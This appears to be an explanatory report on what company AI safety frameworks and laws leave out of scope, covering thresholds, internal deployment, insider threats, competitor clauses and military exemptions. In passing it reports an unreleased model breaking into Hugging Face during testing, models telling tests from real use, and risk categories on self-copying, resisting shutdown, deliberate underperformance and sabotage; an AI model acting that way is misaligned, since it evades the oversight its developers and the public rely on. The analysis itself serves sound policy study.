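# What AI safety frameworks, evaluations and laws leave out of scope, and whether the worst risks lie there

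## Scope exclusions and tail risks: the basic terms

Companies and governments mainly use safety frameworks, evaluations and laws to try to limit severe harm from advanced AI models, the general-purpose programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. A scope exclusion is a model, use, actor, harm, or stage of development or deployment that a framework, evaluation or law does not cover. For example, a company's promise to test a model before public release may not cover the copy its own engineers use, and a law may apply only to large developers. If the most severe risks fall within these exclusions, the public would still face them even if every developer followed every rule.

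### Frameworks, evaluations and system cards

A safety framework is a developer's published policy for identifying and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework. Most frameworks follow an if-then rule. The company picks a few dangerous abilities, such as helping a person with little training make a biological weapon, and sets a capability threshold for each, which is the level of ability at which the framework requires further safeguards. If a model reaches that level, the company must protect the model's files better against theft, restrict what users can do with it, or hold it back until the safeguards are ready. METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks it compared in *Common Elements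 of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

Ability is a stand-in for risk here. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) describe a more direct method, in which a developer states how much a model may raise the likelihood of a given harm, such as a certain amount of economic damage by cybercriminals. Companies have been slow to do this. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks for the organisation SaferAI, and no company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

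A capability evaluation is a test of whether a model has a dangerous ability. It may be a set of expert questions, a simulated computer network for the model to break into, or an "uplift" trial, in which researchers compare novices who attempt a task with the model's help to novices who attempt it without. Evaluators try to draw out everything the model can do, because otherwise the result would be falsely low. They often add a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. A scaffold can let the model work as an agent, pursuing a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. A test score therefore applies to one combination of model, scaffold and task, and may not predict how the same model would perform with better tools. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts,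 finds that it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use, so evaluators could miss a dangerous ability before release.

A system card (some developers call it a model card) is a developer's published report on the tests and safeguards of a particular model. The framework sets out the developer's ongoing commitments, and the card records what the developer did for that model, which is roughly the distinction Stelling and colleagues draw. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, committed in its framework to share evaluation results but then released its Grok 4 model without a card.

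Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily published the first frameworks in late 2023. Frameworks became an industry norm through the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where sixteen companies agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Four more companies joined later, and by December 2025 twelve of the twenty had published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, lists six that had not, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs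 on devices.

Lawmakers then built on the companies' frameworks. The first commitment in the safety chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is to adopt a framework. Signing is optional, but a developer that follows the Code can use it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires large developers of the most advanced models to write, publish and comply with a framework, and allows them to report their test results in a system card. Fines run up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues found it legally unclear what would count as violating a company's own framework. New York's RAISE Act will impose a similar duty from January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

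So a company's choice of what to leave out now has legal consequences. The California statute sets a minimum list of topics, but beyond that list the regulator enforces the text that the company wrote. These texts also change quickly: METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy from September 2023 to version 3.4, five of them since version 3.0 in February 2026. A claim about what a framework omits may therefore not hold for other versions. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* credited five leading companies with fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but found that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits.

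### How an exclusion arises

An express exclusion is one the drafters state in the text. For example, a law on medical AI might include the clause "this Act does not apply to the armed forces".

An exclusion by definition or threshold results from how a term is defined or where a numerical limit is set. Suppose a law governs "advanced models" and defines them as models that cost more than $100 million to train. The law would not cover a model that cost $90 million, even though no clause explicitly excludes it.

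An exclusion by silence occurs when the drafters never mention a matter. For example, a company might describe in detail the tests it runs before public release but write nothing about the three months before release when its own staff use the model.

The form of an exclusion matters mostly because it affects how easily people can notice and challenge it. An express exclusion is easy to notice. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) excludes military applications in its opening pages, citing its research focus, though it calls them an important part of the subject. Exclusions made through definitions are harder to notice. The Seoul commitments apply only to "frontier AI", which the two governments define as general-purpose AI that matches or exceeds the most advanced models. On a literal reading, the commitments don't cover a specialised biology model,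 however dangerous it is. They can also stop covering a general-purpose model simply because better ones have appeared, even if its own abilities haven't changed.

Exclusion by silence is the hardest kind to deal with, because readers can't tell whether a risk was left out deliberately or by oversight. Companies seldom explain their omissions. Stelling and colleagues checked whether each of the twelve frameworks gave reasons for leaving out known kinds of risk, and only Anthropic, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 scored above 10%.

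### What gets left out

Exclusions can be based on several factors. The most familiar is purpose, as when a rule covers commercial use but not military or intelligence use. Another is how a model is released. A developer can keep a model on its own servers, where it can monitor for misuse and withdraw access, or publish an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Safeguards that depend on the developer's servers don't work on downloaded copies.

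Rules also differ in which stages of a model's life they cover. Many take effect at public release. Training, testing and internal deployment (the use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not the public can use it too) come before that point. Downstream modification comes after it, when someone changes a released model, for example through further training. Rules also differ by kind of attacker, since a threshold may cover help to amateurs but not help to a state weapons programme, or the reverse. Some differ by size of developer, which drafters usually measure in revenue or computing power.

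The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) reserves frameworks chiefly for risks with four features. The harm must be severe and large in scale, there must be a credible path to it, and it must be sudden or irreversible once it starts. The model must also create heightened marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what other available models and tools already make possible. A harm that builds up slowly and can be undone fits these criteria poorly, even if the total is enormous. Marginal risk also depends on what the model is compared with. If every developer compares its new model with its rivals' latest, each increase in risk can look small while the overall danger climbs. The Forum acknowledges this problem, which it calls "risk creep".

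A case can fall outside a rule's scope for several reasons at once. For example, a start-up might download an open-weight model, train it further to break into computer networks and sell the resulting agent to an army. The purpose, type of release, stage of development and size of the developer could each exclude this case from a given rule.

### Tail risk

A tail risk is a harm that is unlikely in any given year but so severe that it may account for most of the expected harm, which is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. The name comes from the thin end, or tail, of a probability curve, where rare and extreme events lie.

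*Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers might justify the safety of advanced AI, gives the example of a car's brake cable. The cable may snap so rarely that it never fails in testing, but some cable will snap once the maker has sold enough cars, so a clean test record is weak evidence about the tail. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) adds a reason to expect such events from AI, because many AI systems, people and institutions interact, and failures in such systems occasionally cascade. Testing one model at a time is unlikely to reveal a cascade.

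Casualty thresholds for "severe" or "catastrophic" risks differ by a factor of up to 20,000. The State of California counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion in property. The UK's National Risk Register, which the Frontier Model Forum cites, sets the threshold at more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an expert survey, set it at more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or an intangible harm of equivalent scale. Two people who agree on every fact about an excluded area can therefore still disagree on whether it holds catastrophic risks, because they use different thresholds.

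### Unexamined, dangerous, or most of the danger

Arguments about exclusions tend to run together three claims that need quite different evidence.

1. The excluded area is unexamined. This is a claim about what people have done, and one can check it by reading the rules and counting the tests. Being outside one framework is not enough to establish it, because a government laboratory or a university group may be studying exactly that area.
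2. The excluded area contains severe risks. A single solid demonstration can support this. If researchers strip the safeguards from an open-weight model and it then gives real help with a deadly pathogen, there is a severe risk among open-weight models, whatever anyone has or has not examined.
3. The excluded area contains most of the severe risk. This is a comparison, and no demonstration inside the area can settle it. One also needs an estimate of the risk that the rules do cover. The models on developers' own servers may be more capable and have far more users than the open-weight ones, and in that case most of the danger could still sit within scope.

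It is easy to make the mistake of inferring the third claim from the second, especially after reading about a vivid experiment. The opposite mistake is to assume that companies already have the worst risks in scope because they chose their list of harms for severity. That reasoning has some force for kinds of harm, but much less for limits based on purpose, type of release or size of developer, because those limits can exclude cases of any harm on the list. For example, an epidemic is no milder because the model that helped someone start it came from a small company.

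### Good reasons for leaving things out

An exclusion is not a fault in itself, since another body may already cover the subject. Bengio and colleagues addressed bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts in the 2025 edition of their review but dropped them from the 2026 edition, partly to complement a United Nations scientific panel. That is a good reason only if the other body does the work. As a small example of incomplete coverage, the chairs of the EU Code described remaining legal gaps around the AI Act, including whistleblower protection, in a statement among artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

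Another good reason to limit scope is that a rule covering everything may not examine any of it well. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, drew on every public document a company had issued. For the later study, Stelling and colleagues assessed only frameworks, which let them score 780 combinations of company and criterion and publish more than 100,000 words of reasons. They said they had chosen rigour over scope.

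A broad scope can burden companies and sometimes keep a bill from becoming law. California's governor vetoed an earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Its successor, which an analysis for the California State Assembly called "much narrower", passed. Legislators wrote into it that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but that those companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that a further law may then be necessary. This exclusion was therefore deliberate and, at least on paper, provisional.

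To judge any exclusion, we need to know what it leaves out, who else covers it and with what powers, and what harm researchers have demonstrated there or the public has already suffered. Harm is the hardest of these to establish, because rules that exclude something often do not require anyone to report accidents involving it either. In California, a developer of frontier models must report a critical safety incident involving one of them within 15 days. The law only encourages reports about the developer's other general-purpose models, so a short list of incidents involving those models could mean that few occurred or that developers did not have to report them.

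## What company safety frameworks exclude

The recent safety frameworks of Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta focus on a short list of severe harms and on public release. They require less of the companies when only staff use a model, when harm builds up slowly, when attackers have inside access or state backing, and when rival models already pose the same risk.

Google published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in April, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is the second version of its framework, previously called the Frontier AI Framework. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out its own approach to the most serious risks, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how it meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. Constantin (2026) reported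 in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was replacing much of the Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI still used it to rate a new model in *Path to Astra* on September 1.

### Before and after release

Google exempts the period before release more plainly than the others. It sets misuse thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for cyberattacks and for harmful manipulation. When a model reaches one, Google has to judge whether safeguards such as refusal training and monitoring have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. It requires this judgement only for external deployment, and expressly exempts internal deployment and further development.

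Google applies a broader version of the test to models that could greatly speed up or automate AI research, and to models capable of evading basic oversight. For these models, the test also covers "high-risk internal deployment", meaning employee use that could enable a severe threat, such as building the company's security systems or automating AI research. The test still doesn't cover further development, so Google can keep training a model that has crossed any of these thresholds without first showing that its safeguards work, as long as it judges that the model's files are secure enough.

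The exemption for internal use rests on the idea that misuse comes mainly from outsiders, who can't reach a model that only employees use. Google considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient protection against misuse by its own staff. This argument is reasonable for biological weapons, since somebody has to ask the model for help and then do the laboratory work. It is weaker for cyberattacks, because a model that can break into computers may do so without a malicious user. Constantin reports that one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing in 2026. Under Google's rules, cyber ability alone would not trigger the internal test. The ability to evade oversight could trigger it, but only for high-risk internal use, not for training.

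Google promises a full assessment of dangerous abilities before a new model's first external deployment, but may skip it for a small group of trusted testers if it judges the risk acceptable. It sets no such deadline for models it never deploys externally, although it says it runs its wider risk process at various points during development.

Anthropic relies less on a test before each deployment and now mainly uses the Risk Report, a public assessment every three to six months of how dangerous its models are and why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. A report must cover every publicly deployed model. It must cover an internal model only if Anthropic has determined that the model could pose risks from automated research or from high-stakes misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions where it could do great damage). Those risks must also significantly exceed those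 of models in an earlier report. Models that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research always qualify. But an internal model whose only new danger was its knowledge of biological weapons would not have to appear in a report until it was publicly deployed.

Anthropic itself determines whether an internal model poses significantly greater risks of these kinds. If it concludes between reports that one does, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of reaching that conclusion, however long staff have already been using the model. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a report is adequate and whether development or deployment should go ahead. They normally inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, afterwards. Outside review is compulsory only when a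 report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. The Trust can request a review in other cases.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers more of development, but only for the most dangerous models. It sets two thresholds in each area that OpenAI tracks. When a model reaches the lower threshold, High, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. At the upper threshold, Critical, OpenAI must also have adequate safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model, and must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. The framework also covers significant agents that only staff use, if they substantially advance what AI can do.

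OpenAI's framework has few rules on the internal use of models at High. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique, notes that only the cyber category triggers safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI specifies these safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. A model would reach High for self-improvement if it gave every OpenAI researcher the equivalent of a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, but the only specific safeguards listed for such a model are security controls. This gap is odd because a company would use a model to improve its own AI mostly in-house.

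The newer Governance Framework is even narrower on this point. It applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally, but it applies to internal models only "in some cases" and only for the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

Meta considers loss of control about as likely in internal deployment as in any other kind. It regularly assesses the catastrophic risk from internal use, but sends a summary to the relevant authorities "as appropriate" and doesn't promise to publish it. Its public reports accompany releases and include evidence from earlier internal use, so outsiders may learn of a problem only once the model is out. Meta also allows trials on a limited percentage of its users, which can be millions of people, before the full report appears. If the model is likely to be more capable than earlier ones in a dangerous area, Meta does a preliminary assessment before these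 trials.

Under the frameworks, companies deal with modifications made after a model's release mostly by trying to anticipate them. If OpenAI or Meta plans to publish a model's weights, it intends to train a test copy further, as an attacker might, to see how dangerous the model could become. This covers modification only once, at the time of release. If somebody later finds a better way to train the model for harm, the company can update its assessment but can't add safeguards to copies already downloaded. OpenAI concedes that any one-time test gives a lower bound on what a model can do.

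### Harms that do not meet the entry criteria

The OpenAI framework of April 2025 is unusually explicit about how a danger gets onto its list. OpenAI tracks an ability only if it creates a risk that meets five criteria:

1. Plausible: OpenAI can identify a chain of causes by which the ability would lead to severe harm.
2. Measurable: tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
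3. Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
4. Net new: nobody could cause the harm at that scale, at that cost or with those resources using the tools of about 2021, without frontier AI.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm immediately, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

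A risk that fails any one of the five requirements is excluded. Measurability is the most questionable requirement, because it depends on the state of testing as well as on the danger. For example, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological abilities from its tracked list to a set of "research categories", which it studies without setting thresholds. One reason was that a bomb-maker needs fissile material and specialised equipment, which is a good reason to think the risk from a chatbot is low. The other was that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, which makes the risk hard for OpenAI to assess but does not reduce it.

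The research categories also include a model's ability to act alone for long periods, to copy itself and resist shutdown, to deliberately underperform in tests, and to undermine safeguards. OpenAI does not consider the first two well enough understood to track fully. It lists potential responses to each, such as requiring evidence of protection against misalignment. These responses are weaker than the fixed thresholds for tracked categories, which let outsiders know in advance what OpenAI must do.

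Strict criteria can still be justified. If nobody can test whether a threshold has been crossed, a company cannot use it to decide when to stop. A long list of risks could also draw effort away from those the company can measure. OpenAI says it made its criteria strict so that the most severe risks receive attention in proportion to their size.

The most prominent exclusion was persuasion, which OpenAI tracked in the first version of its framework and removed from the second, stating that the risks did not fit the criteria. It did not say which criterion they failed, though it pointed to its definition of severe harm. An influence campaign that swings an election may cause no deaths or physical damage, so its harm is hard to express in deaths or dollars. It may also work gradually, and propagandists already had plenty of tools in 2021. OpenAI added that many of the challenges of persuasion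 need society-wide solutions.

According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, other measures now cover persuasion: the Model Spec (its published rules for how models should behave), restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These could stop a good deal of abuse, but none sets a level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI must hold a model back, which tracking would have done.

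Manipulation partly returned a year later in OpenAI's Governance Framework, which lists it as one of four systemic risks, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and defines no levels of ability for it, arguing that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. Google does have a threshold for manipulation, though it also calls this exploratory and isn't yet sure how to measure the risk. A model reaches the threshold if it can substantially and systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, in a way likely to cause severe harm.

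Meta's four criteria closely resemble OpenAI's, which OpenAI credits partly to Meta's first version. Meta does not separately require risks to be measurable, but it counts a risk as plausible only if it can define a scenario that it can simulate. Meta acknowledges that some catastrophic harms may fail the criteria because they "unfold gradually" or because people can partly remedy them. It assigns these harms to company processes outside the framework.

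Meta's three risk areas are cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks, and loss of control. Loss of control is the main addition to the first version, which covered only the other two. Meta judged that it couldn't foresee every way loss of control might cause a catastrophe, so it didn't try to list them. It instead tracks failures in its ability to evaluate a model before deployment and to monitor it in operation, because these controls would have to fail first. It assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow from such failures. This is a sensible way to include a risk whose final harm is hard to simulate, and a company could try something similar for other slow or diffuse dangers.

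The table below compares the areas in which each framework sets a threshold or tier of ability.

| Risk area | Google | Anthropic | OpenAI, Preparedness | OpenAI, Governance | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Yes | No | Under study | Named, no tier | No |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
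| Manipulation | Exploratory | No | No | Named, no tier | No |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Within loss of control | Within loss of control |
| Misalignment or loss of control | Yes | Yes | Under study | Mostly exploratory | Yes |

Anthropic is the only one of the four companies without a cyberattack threshold. Its four thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic says it wants to limit the policy to the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and that its usage rules and other research address further concerns. The policy therefore doesn't commit the company to any action if its models reach a particular level of hacking ability, though this doesn't show that Anthropic ignores cyberattacks.

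Even a risk on the list can fall outside a threshold's definition. Anthropic considers AI research automated if its models could replace its whole research staff at competitive cost, or if AI is plausibly behind a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Its staff had debated whether the second condition is met when AI tools greatly speed up progress but other factors slow it by as much, leaving the overall pace unchanged. In July 2026 Anthropic decided that it is not, because the company wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. The definition suits that purpose, but a company could come to depend heavily on AI systems to do its research without crossing this part of the threshold.

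Severity thresholds also vary, even within one company. The Governance Framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, while the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. An attack that killed 500 people would count as severe only under the Governance Framework. But the Governance Framework depends on legal thresholds for computing power, and the Preparedness Framework does not. A model trained with less computing power could therefore fall outside the Governance Framework but still be covered by the Preparedness Framework, despite its higher threshold for harm.

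This division affects which promises a regulator can enforce. OpenAI designates the Governance Framework as its official framework under California law, although it calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic also uses separate documents to meet legal requirements that differ from its policy. The easiest commitments to enforce may therefore be outside the companies' best-known safety policies.

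### Attackers who do not count

A company can cover biological weapons in its framework and still decide not to defend the model against certain people who might steal it. Such exclusions are easy to miss because they usually appear in the details of a security standard.

In May 2025, according to its changelog, Anthropic narrowed its standard for preventing theft of a model's weights (its trained parameters). The standard was part of ASL-3, the third of the AI Safety Levels into which the company's policy then grouped protections. After the change, the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or against employees whom a state had compromised. Previously it had expressly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

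Anthropic reasoned that the biological and chemical danger ASL-3 addressed came from large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model. It thought this more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a method of getting around the safeguards that works on almost any request, than through theft, which few employees could carry out anyway. For automated AI research, its main worry was that a model might sabotage the company's work from within, which requires no theft.

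The first argument holds only if a thief keeps the model private. An employee who published the weights would give everybody an unguarded copy, and Anthropic couldn't fix the leak as it might fix a jailbreak. Such a leak is unlikely because few insiders could carry it out, but safety frameworks exist to prevent rare and severe events like this. Anthropic seems to accept a similar point for more advanced models. For automated research, it recommends that the whole industry prevent even malicious employees with the highest access, up to the chief executive, from using AI to cause a catastrophe. It does not promise to meet its industry-wide recommendations on its own. Its own plans at that level include logging all critical AI development work and using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff.

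Google, by contrast, raised its recommended security in April 2026. For its weapons, cyber and manipulation thresholds, it now recommends protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, but not the protection needed against states. It acknowledges that "well-resourced state actors" might want a model that reaches the cyber threshold, but considers stronger security probably unjustified because defenders could also use AI to protect themselves and because it would greatly hinder innovation. For the most advanced threshold, a model that can fully automate the work of any AI research team at Google, it recommends much stronger security but stresses that the whole industry must adopt it.

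Thresholds for misuse may also exclude some attackers. Google's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covers help to people with low to medium resources, so help to a strong state programme would not by itself reach it. Such a programme already employs experts and probably gains less from a model than a small group would. But if a modest gain let the programme produce a new pathogen, it could matter more than a large gain for amateurs. OpenAI tries to address this by basing its High threshold on help for novices and its Critical threshold partly on help for experts making novel threats. Anthropic has a separate threshold for well-funded teams, and Meta considers both state and non-state attackers.

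### Weaker protection when rivals are no safer

Companies can also relax their standards because of what competitors do, on the grounds that the marginal risk is small. Suppose a rival has released a model that gives attackers the same help as yours and has no safeguards. An attacker blocked by your safeguards can use the rival's model instead, so your safeguards prevent little harm. They may also drive customers to the less careful company.

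Google applies this reasoning to both misuse and security. When it decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it may consider the abilities and safeguards of other publicly available models. It may also accept less security for a model's files than it recommends if that security matches or exceeds that of comparable models, or if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

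OpenAI attaches more conditions. It may lower its requirements if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must also conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom. But if the other developer has no safeguards, nearly any safeguard would satisfy it, and only the condition about overall risk would stop a large reduction.

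Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever competitors did. The current version replaces this commitment with plans that Anthropic expects to carry out regardless of what others do, and more ambitious recommendations for the industry. Anthropic argues that if careful companies stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development and the careful ones would lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models.

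Anthropic still promises to delay development or deployment in two situations, both involving models past the automated-research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has strong safety measures, it must delay until it matches those measures.

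Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor has weak safeguards. A binding promise would arguably be most useful in that situation, though a company that kept one alone might also achieve the least there. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases outside the two promises. If it relies heavily on marginal risk to justify going ahead while industry-wide risk is high, it must publish its analysis of competitors and get approval from its board and the Trust. Google's text requires less scrutiny than this.

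The competitor clauses differ from the fixed baselines in the companies' thresholds. OpenAI compares the help a model gives weapon-makers with the tools of 2021, and Google compares it with a world without generative AI. These baselines prevent the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum warns about, but the competitor clauses let companies use a moving baseline later, when they choose safeguards. A single open-weight release by a careless developer could give several companies lasting grounds to relax their safeguards at the same time.

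### Scores for twelve frameworks

The four companies above may not be typical, but the SaferAI study compared twelve companies' frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored them against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells mainly to businesses, scored lowest, at 8%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall lay in steps that at least one competitor had already taken.

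Most companies scored near zero on committing to look for risks that nobody has yet identified, which is the result most relevant to scope. They generally worked from set categories such as weapons and cyberattacks and described no process for detecting others. Without such a process, a framework can keep omitting a risk until an accident exposes the gap. Some current frameworks do include the beginnings of a process. Meta, for example, describes workshops with experts to find new catastrophic outcomes, and plans new tests if they find any.

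Vague wording can create further exclusions, because a risk can be formally in scope while the company promises nothing definite about it. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate", and did not make clear who would make the final decision. Several measured their risk against that of competitors, which carries the same danger of risk creep. Protections against loss of control were often only research plans.

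The companies had also weakened some commitments over time without a clear explanation. The study found that outsiders can't easily tell a reasonable update from a retreat unless companies publish their changes and the reasons for them. Readers can see who Anthropic removed from the scope of its ASL-3 security standard, and dispute the reasons, only because its changelog records both.

These percentages rate companies' documents rather than their safety. A company may do more than it has written down, or fail to do what it promised. The researchers checked whether commitments were present but didn't assess their quality, and scoring required judgement. They also compared a young industry with ones that have had decades to develop their methods, so low scores are unsurprising. The scores are also becoming outdated, since Google and Anthropic have both issued new versions of their frameworks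 in 2026.

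## What laws and government schemes exclude

Like company frameworks, laws leave out much of what happens before a model's release. They also exempt armed forces, intelligence agencies, universities and smaller developers. Lawmakers usually justify an exemption by saying that they lack the legal power, the subject is too secret, or the rule would cost too much or slow innovation.

The European Union's AI Act is the broadest of these laws. Its obligations for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026). California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026 (legal summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The White House has drawn up a voluntary scheme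 for testing models before release.

| Rule | Status | Models with the main safety duties | Size of developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In effect for general-purpose models | Over 10²⁵ training operations | Any |
| California SB 53 | In effect | Over 10²⁶ training operations | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Over 10²⁶ training operations | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
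| US testing framework | Voluntary, finalised August 2026 | Reportedly closed models with state-of-the-art abilities | No reported limit |

### Military and national security purposes

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies to private companies, such as defence contractors, as well as public bodies.

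The EU AI Act excludes systems used "exclusively" for defence, and its *Recital 24* covers mixed cases. If a company sells an image-recognition system to both an army and a police force, the company must make the system comply with the Act, but the Act doesn't cover the army's use of it. An army's use of a civilian system is also excluded, whether or not the army modifies it. If a police force borrows a system built for war, the police must make sure that it complies.

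The recital's main reason is that national security is the sole responsibility of each member state under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union. The drafters also thought that rules on military AI fit better in international law, which already governs the use of lethal force.

Critics dispute the argument about competence. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice held that the national security exception covers only purely governmental activity, so EU law applies once a government places obligations on private companies. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that Article 2(3) conflicts with this case law because it also exempts private bodies. Only a new case could settle whether it does.

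Vogiatzoglou also doubts that the exclusion will matter much in practice. To benefit from the exclusion, a company that sells to both police and intelligence agencies would have to build two versions of its product, which may not be profitable. EU data protection law still applies when an agency uses personal data that private companies collected. These limits help against excessive surveillance, but they do little about the most destructive military uses, since a cyberweapon may not process personal data.

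National law could fill some of the gap. Constantino and van der Linden (2025) point out in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation* that Dutch law already requires the country's intelligence service to use accurate data and trustworthy algorithms. They worry more about countries whose agencies have a record of questionable practices. They also doubt that international law is a good substitute, because courts usually punish violations years later, if at all.

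The definitions of "catastrophic risk" in the two US state laws similarly exclude risk from lawful activity of the federal government (section 22757.11(c)(2)(B) in California and section 1420(3)(b)(ii) in New York). A developer that sells a model to the Pentagon must still have a framework for it, but the framework need not address what the Pentagon lawfully does with the model. US states have little power to regulate the federal government in any case.

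The Council of Europe, an international human rights organisation with more members than the EU, made the same choice in its Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024. Under Article 3(2), a country need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, though these must still respect international law and democratic institutions. Article 3(4) leaves out national defence entirely. An earlier draft exempted only "essential" national security interests, according to Constantino and van der Linden, but the final text omits that word. The exemption is hard to justify, as Verfassungsblog notes, because the European Convention on Human Rights has no such exclusion. But that treaty still binds the Council's member states, so their security services remain subject to human rights law.

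The United Nations General Assembly set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 and limited it to non-military matters. The panel assesses evidence and makes no rules, so the limit exempts nobody from a duty, but it leaves governments without the panel's assessment of military AI. Other UN forums handle arms control, but they mainly negotiate rules rather than review research.

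### Research, testing and open-source models

The AI Act has two exclusions for research. Article 2(6) covers systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) covers research, testing and development activity before a system reaches the market or goes into service. Lawmakers wanted to protect innovation, and it would be odd to make a university file compliance papers for an experiment that stays in the laboratory.

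Companies could interpret both exclusions too broadly, for example by describing nearly everything their staff do with an unreleased model as research. Kwon and Casper read Article 2(6) narrowly. They think it covers models that scientists deliberately train to misbehave so they can study the fault, for example, but not a model that speeds up a company's commercial development. They also think Article 2(8) covers only what happens before a model is deployed, and they count use inside the company as deployment. Constantino and van der Linden are less confident about the research exclusion and think people may misuse it.

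The EU's Code of Practice narrows the testing exclusion for the most powerful models. Developers that sign it agree to assess severe risks throughout a model's life, including during development, but only for models that already fall within the AI Act.

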